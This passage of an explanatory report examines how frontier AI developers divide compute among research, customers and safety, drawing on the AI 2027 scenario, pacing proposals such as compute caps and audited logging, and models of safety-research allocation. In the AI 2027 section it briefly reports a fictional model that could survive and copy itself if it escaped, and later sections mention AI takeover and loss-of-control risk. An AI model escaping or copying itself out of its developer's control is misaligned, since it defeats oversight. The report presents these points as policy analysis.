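The interviews also took place before the models of 2026 came out. Field and colleagues defined the systems broadly, as any that could meaningfully contribute to developing frontier models. Developers have since sold models that meet this definition, including one that OpenAI rated High for AI self-improvement. By this definition, the most common prediction has not come true so far. But some interviewees may have been thinking of a system that could replace a researcher altogether, and no company has said it has one.

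### The developer in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes a fictional developer, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind it. The scenario was published after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The AI 2027 compute forecast, by Romeo Dean, estimates how a leading developer would split its compute. Dean calls this part a best guess rather than an informed forecast. The last row of the table shows customers' share multiplied by total compute.

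| | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
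| Compute for customers (H100-equivalents) | 83,000 | 1.1 million | 1.4 million | 2.0 million |

Even in this scenario about a race to automate research, the compute that customers use for ordinary work grows about 24-fold, though their share of the total falls by more than half. The amount they use shrinks only in the last quarter of 2027, from about 2.2 million H100-equivalents to 2.0 million, as OpenBrain reaches superintelligence.

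Most of the compute taken away from customers goes to experiments. Dean keeps the share for running AI researchers at 6% because a developer with plenty of AI labour would be short of compute to test its ideas. In the story, OpenBrain similarly uses 6% of its compute in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of its best model and 25% for experiments.

Dean's forecast for 2026 was close to what Anthropic's accounts later suggested. He expected customers to get 28% of the compute, and Anthropic's paying and free users took at most 34% in the first half of that year. His revenue and spending figures for 2026 imply about $5.40 of revenue for each dollar of compute spent on customers. If free access counts as serving customers, as it does in Dean's figures, Anthropic earned about the same. For 2027 his figures imply about $7 per dollar, so turning customers away would become more costly even as their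 share of compute fell.

### When OpenBrain sells a weaker model

In the story, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026, once competitors have matched its previous public model, and a version that costs a tenth as much later that year. In January 2027 it withholds Agent-2, officially because tests show that the model could survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain also wants to focus on its own research. In a note to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the company has no particular reason to release a product yet because further training is still improving the model so much.

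OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 internal in March as well. In July, competitors' models approach the level OpenBrain had reached in January, and OpenBrain responds by selling Agent-3-mini. It is less capable than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much, but it is better than a typical OpenBrain employee. OpenBrain distills it from Agent-3 so that serving customers will not slow internal work. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, and startups set out to automate nearly every office profession. Agent-4, which follows in September, stays inside the company.

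OpenBrain withholds its strongest models but still automates ordinary jobs, with a delay of about six months. The interviewee who expected companies to hold back a base model and sell distilled ones described much the same policy. In 2026, OpenAI also shelved a model and sold a cheaper one, though it cited safety as the reason.

The length of the delay depends on OpenBrain's lead. Its competitors need six months to approach its January model, whereas the top model in Epoch AI's ranking has recently kept its lead for about seven weeks. A developer that followed OpenBrain's rule with so short a lead would have to release something much sooner. But the ranking covers only public models, and a company's private lead could be longer.

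### What the authors have revised

AI 2027 was never a confident forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was its writers' most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they had already postponed their median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that a developer's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In December they replaced a graph of AI capabilities that they had generated incorrectly.

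In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, released in August 2026 but recorded earlier that year, Lifland described later changes to his and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, but he still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Lifland's own median was 2035, or perhaps 2034. He thought recent events, such as the growth in revenue from Claude Code, might bring the dates forward again. In April 2026, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published an update with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

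How developers divide their compute depends more on how fast AI progresses after coding is automated than on when that happens. OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. Lifland's median estimate for a similar stretch is now two years, with a one-in-five chance that it takes about ten years or longer. A developer with plenty of cash could neglect its customers for nine months, but over several years it would need revenue or very patient investors to pay for its chips. A slower transition therefore favours the market-demand argument.

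### What a scenario can show

Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to make the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail, and that many of the details were unlikely on their own. Adding details makes any story less likely. If five events each have an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is about 33% (0.8^5).

Always choosing the most likely event can leave a scenario with too few surprises. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always chose the likelier outcome would never include it, although it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. The scenario's writers therefore had to include some surprises, knowing that each one was probably wrong.

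The OpenBrain scenario shows that a developer could, without contradiction, put most of its new compute into research, keep its best model private and still automate office work through a cheaper one. It doesn't show how likely that combination is, and different assumptions lead to other scenarios. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* has five scenarios, which vary in how fast AI research accelerates and in whether one developer or several lead. In some of them, progress levels off and companies turn to narrower systems for particular applications. A developer in that position would have little reason to take compute away from customers.

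AI Futures Project presents its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario therefore doesn't show how AI Futures Project expects developers to behave if governments leave them alone.

The interviews and *AI 2027* are not fully independent evidence either. Interviewees discussed the scenario before being asked whether companies would release their models, so those who had read it had just been thinking about a developer that kept its best systems to itself. Those who had not read it were given a summary that covered the automation of research but not OpenBrain's release decisions, so it was less likely to influence their answers. Field and colleagues do not report how many interviewees had read the scenario.

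## Proposals to set the split by rule

Governments could set the split between research and customers by law. Most proposals to do so come from people who want to slow AI research for safety reasons, which they call pacing the frontier. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice and that many of the suggested mechanisms are flawed. Limits on research compute, one of the more concrete suggestions, would affect ordinary jobs because developers would probably use the freed chips to serve customers.

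AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively suggests that developers use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving their models. Developers would keep earning revenue, but they would have to stop training on customers' data and buying AI-generated data, because otherwise they could count model improvement as work for customers. They would also publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used its safety chips to improve its models would then be funding research that its competitors could also use, so auditors would not have to decide which research counts as safety. But researchers might then avoid using the company's real code in their experiments, which would make the results less useful.

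AI Futures Project acknowledges that fixed shares provide most of their extra time early, when systems are fairly weak, although time matters more later. One of its alternatives would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could then get a developer's best model before the developer's own researchers could use it to build the next one. This reverses the order expected under the crowding-out argument, though the developer could still put most of its chips into research with an older model.

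### Logging and auditing compute

The most detailed plan is by Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November. Romeo Dean also wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027. The plan starts with verified disclosure, which works in four steps:

1. The company logs all the compute it uses, with the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. For inference, the log also records the model and whether the output feeds into training. For research, it records the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job.
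2. The company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, and uses AI and human reviewers to separate capability research from other work.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes compute used to run experiments on algorithms, generate training data, train stronger models and run the AI workers that support these tasks. They concede that the line is hard to define crisply, but think its exact position matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute that falls outside the definition.

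The second part of the plan would move compute away from capability research. The table shows the plan's two example disclosures, which are illustrations, not measurements of any company.

| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output used for training | 2% | about 1% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
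| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability compute, the sum of the second and third rows, is 66% without pacing and 20% with it. Customers receive about 70% of the compute that pacing frees.

Such a rule would give developers a strong reason to cheat. In the earlier example of a falling price, the developer puts 60 of its 100 units into research. If a rule limits research to 20 units, another unit of research is worth $3 million, while the last unit sold adds $200,000 to revenue. The developer would therefore gain about $2.8 million from each unit of research it passed off as customer service.

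Dean and Larsen expect companies to evade the rule through their logging, their classification of work and their use of outside compute. They also expect misreporting without deliberate lies, because people who have to meet a target tend to classify doubtful cases generously. They think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. Nobody has yet tried such a system. If the 6% means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 20% for research could be using 26%. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, its research would run about 14% faster than the auditor thought.

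They also want misreporting to have legal consequences. Companies would first include the figures in the safety frameworks required by SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later report them in financial disclosures or under a regulation with real penalties. Chief executives and boards would then have reason to check the figures themselves.

### What developers disclose now

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends more limited steps. Besides the tracking inside companies described earlier, it recommends that governments develop confidential reporting, with the figures perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. Independent researchers would make estimates from public sources. Confidential reporting would protect commercial secrets, but an industry total could not show which developer was moving chips away from its customers.

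Anthropic has published limited data on how it uses its compute. Business Today reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work used around 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. The 12% applies only to that portion, so it is not a share of all Anthropic's compute or a doubling of the 6%. For example, if AI-driven research used 30 of every 100 units of research compute, safety would get 3.6 of those 30 units and 2.4 of the other 70, for a total of 6.

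If research takes about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, 6% of research compute is about 4% of the total. Dean and Larsen give other research the same share in their example without pacing. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative. It also notes that compute is an imperfect measure of safety work, some of which depends more on human expertise, and that the industry has no standard method for such figures. A single week may also not be typical.

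### Who should pay for safety research

A regulator that wants more safety research has to take the compute from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources. Its model uses the full-speed split from Gan's earlier paper and the same 18-month period, which ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. The regulator tries to minimise the probability that people lose control of AI, subject to two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, or about 2.1 months' worth, and no capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

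Taking compute from customers immediately reduces the services they receive. Taking a percentage point from capability research delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available to them when capability research stops. However, it reduces the risk 25% more than taking the same compute from customers, because safety researchers have longer to work before each new capability arrives.

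The cheaper source therefore depends on how much customers gain when the period ends. With customers paying for the extra safety work at a constant rate, their share falls to 35.2%. Since Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of compute, raising their share to c at the end multiplies that value by √(c/0.352). Capability research is the cheaper source if this is less than 1.343, which means that

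c < 0.352 × 1.343² = 63.5%.

If all the freed chips can serve customers, the customers' share of compute rises to 95%, and customers should be the ones to give up compute. If none can, perhaps because the company built them into systems suited only to training, the customers' share stays at 45%, and capability research should give up compute too. The table shows the simulated risk under several rules.

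| Rule | Research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, at a constant rate | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, mostly early on | 50% | Over a third at first, later 5% | The rest | 51.0% |
| Research pays, when customers cannot use the freed chips | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Early safety work does more good because it protects against all the later risk, and customers lose less from it because their compute and models are still modest. The 75%, like much of the scenario, is AI Futures Project's judgement. If the risk at full speed were 25%, the early safety work would reduce it to 14%, and the 63.5% threshold would not change.

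Other assumptions matter more. The model assumes that a single developer follows the regulator's orders, that the danger ends when the period does, and that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If nine tenths needed none, the threshold would exceed 100%, so research should give up compute regardless of what happened to the freed chips. The same is true if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, because losing a percentage point then delays it less.

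Gan believes Anthropic may be above that level, since at least 73% of its compute spending in early 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes serving free users and the company's own use of Claude. Downing's lower limit of 66% for training, research and internal use would fall to about 62% if safety work were excluded. The accounts are therefore not enough to determine whether Anthropic is above that level.

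In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Gan's formula for research speed gives a similar result. Cutting research from 66% to 15% of compute would lower its speed to √(15/66), or 48%, of what it would have been. Because compute keeps growing, Gan's 18-month period would last about 27 months. That nine-month delay is reasonably close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, though the cap might begin before Gan's period does. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

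### Whether customers would automate more

Raising customers' share from 19% to 51% would immediately give them 2.7 times as much compute. Supporters of pacing often treat this as an advantage. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests that if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, governments should encourage companies to move compute and staff from the riskiest research into serving customers and building new applications, or into making further automation safer. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that one test of any policy is whether it slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible and ideally speeds it up.

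Developers would probably have to lower their prices to sell that much more. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one, so a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. Selling 2.7 times as much would then require a price cut of about 60%. If the price of an accelerator-hour fell from $3 to about $1.10, AI could use up to about 13 accelerator-hours, instead of 5, to replace an hour of $15 work without costing more than the worker. The rule would do the most to make automation affordable for low-wage work that needs a lot of compute. The price would fall less if the rule covered only the largest developers, or if customers responded more strongly over time.

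Anthropic could still serve customers profitably after such a cut. In early 2026 it earned an average of $6.84 for each dollar it spent on compute for customers, and with the cut it would earn about $2.50. But with a price elasticity of demand close to one, its revenue would hardly rise, so the extra sales would do little to pay for its chips.

Customers might also be unable to use the extra compute quickly. Anthropic's unmet demand suggests that they would use some of it immediately, but cheaper tokens would not make companies rewrite their software and retrain their staff 2.7 times as fast.

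Slower research would eventually offset customers' gain in compute. Suppose that at full research speed, the compute needed for a given task falls ninefold a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's estimates of falling prices. Cutting capability compute from 66% to 20% would reduce research speed to about 55% of full speed, so the compute needed would fall only 3.3-fold a year (9^0.55). Customers would start with 2.7 times as many chips, but after a year they could do no more work with them than without the rule. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year at full speed, customers could do more work under the rule for about two years.

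This calculation is rough. Chips would keep improving under the rule, so the advantage could last longer. But weaker models would also help researchers less, and the calculation leaves out jobs that today's models cannot do at all. Those jobs could not be automated until a better model existed, and the rule would delay that model from the first day.

Customers might face the delay even if they bought from a developer outside the rule. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers could not learn from American work. If American research slowed, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the open-weight models many of them publish would probably improve more slowly. A bank running one of those models would also wait longer for better automation.

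Some people who want slower AI research would also object to faster automation of ordinary jobs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, lists social instability caused by mass unemployment among the possible reasons to slow down, along with catastrophic risk and runaway AI research. The essay recommends limiting the compute companies use for research and taxing deployment according to how capable the system is. The tax would raise the price of automated work, while the limits on research would free chips to do that work.
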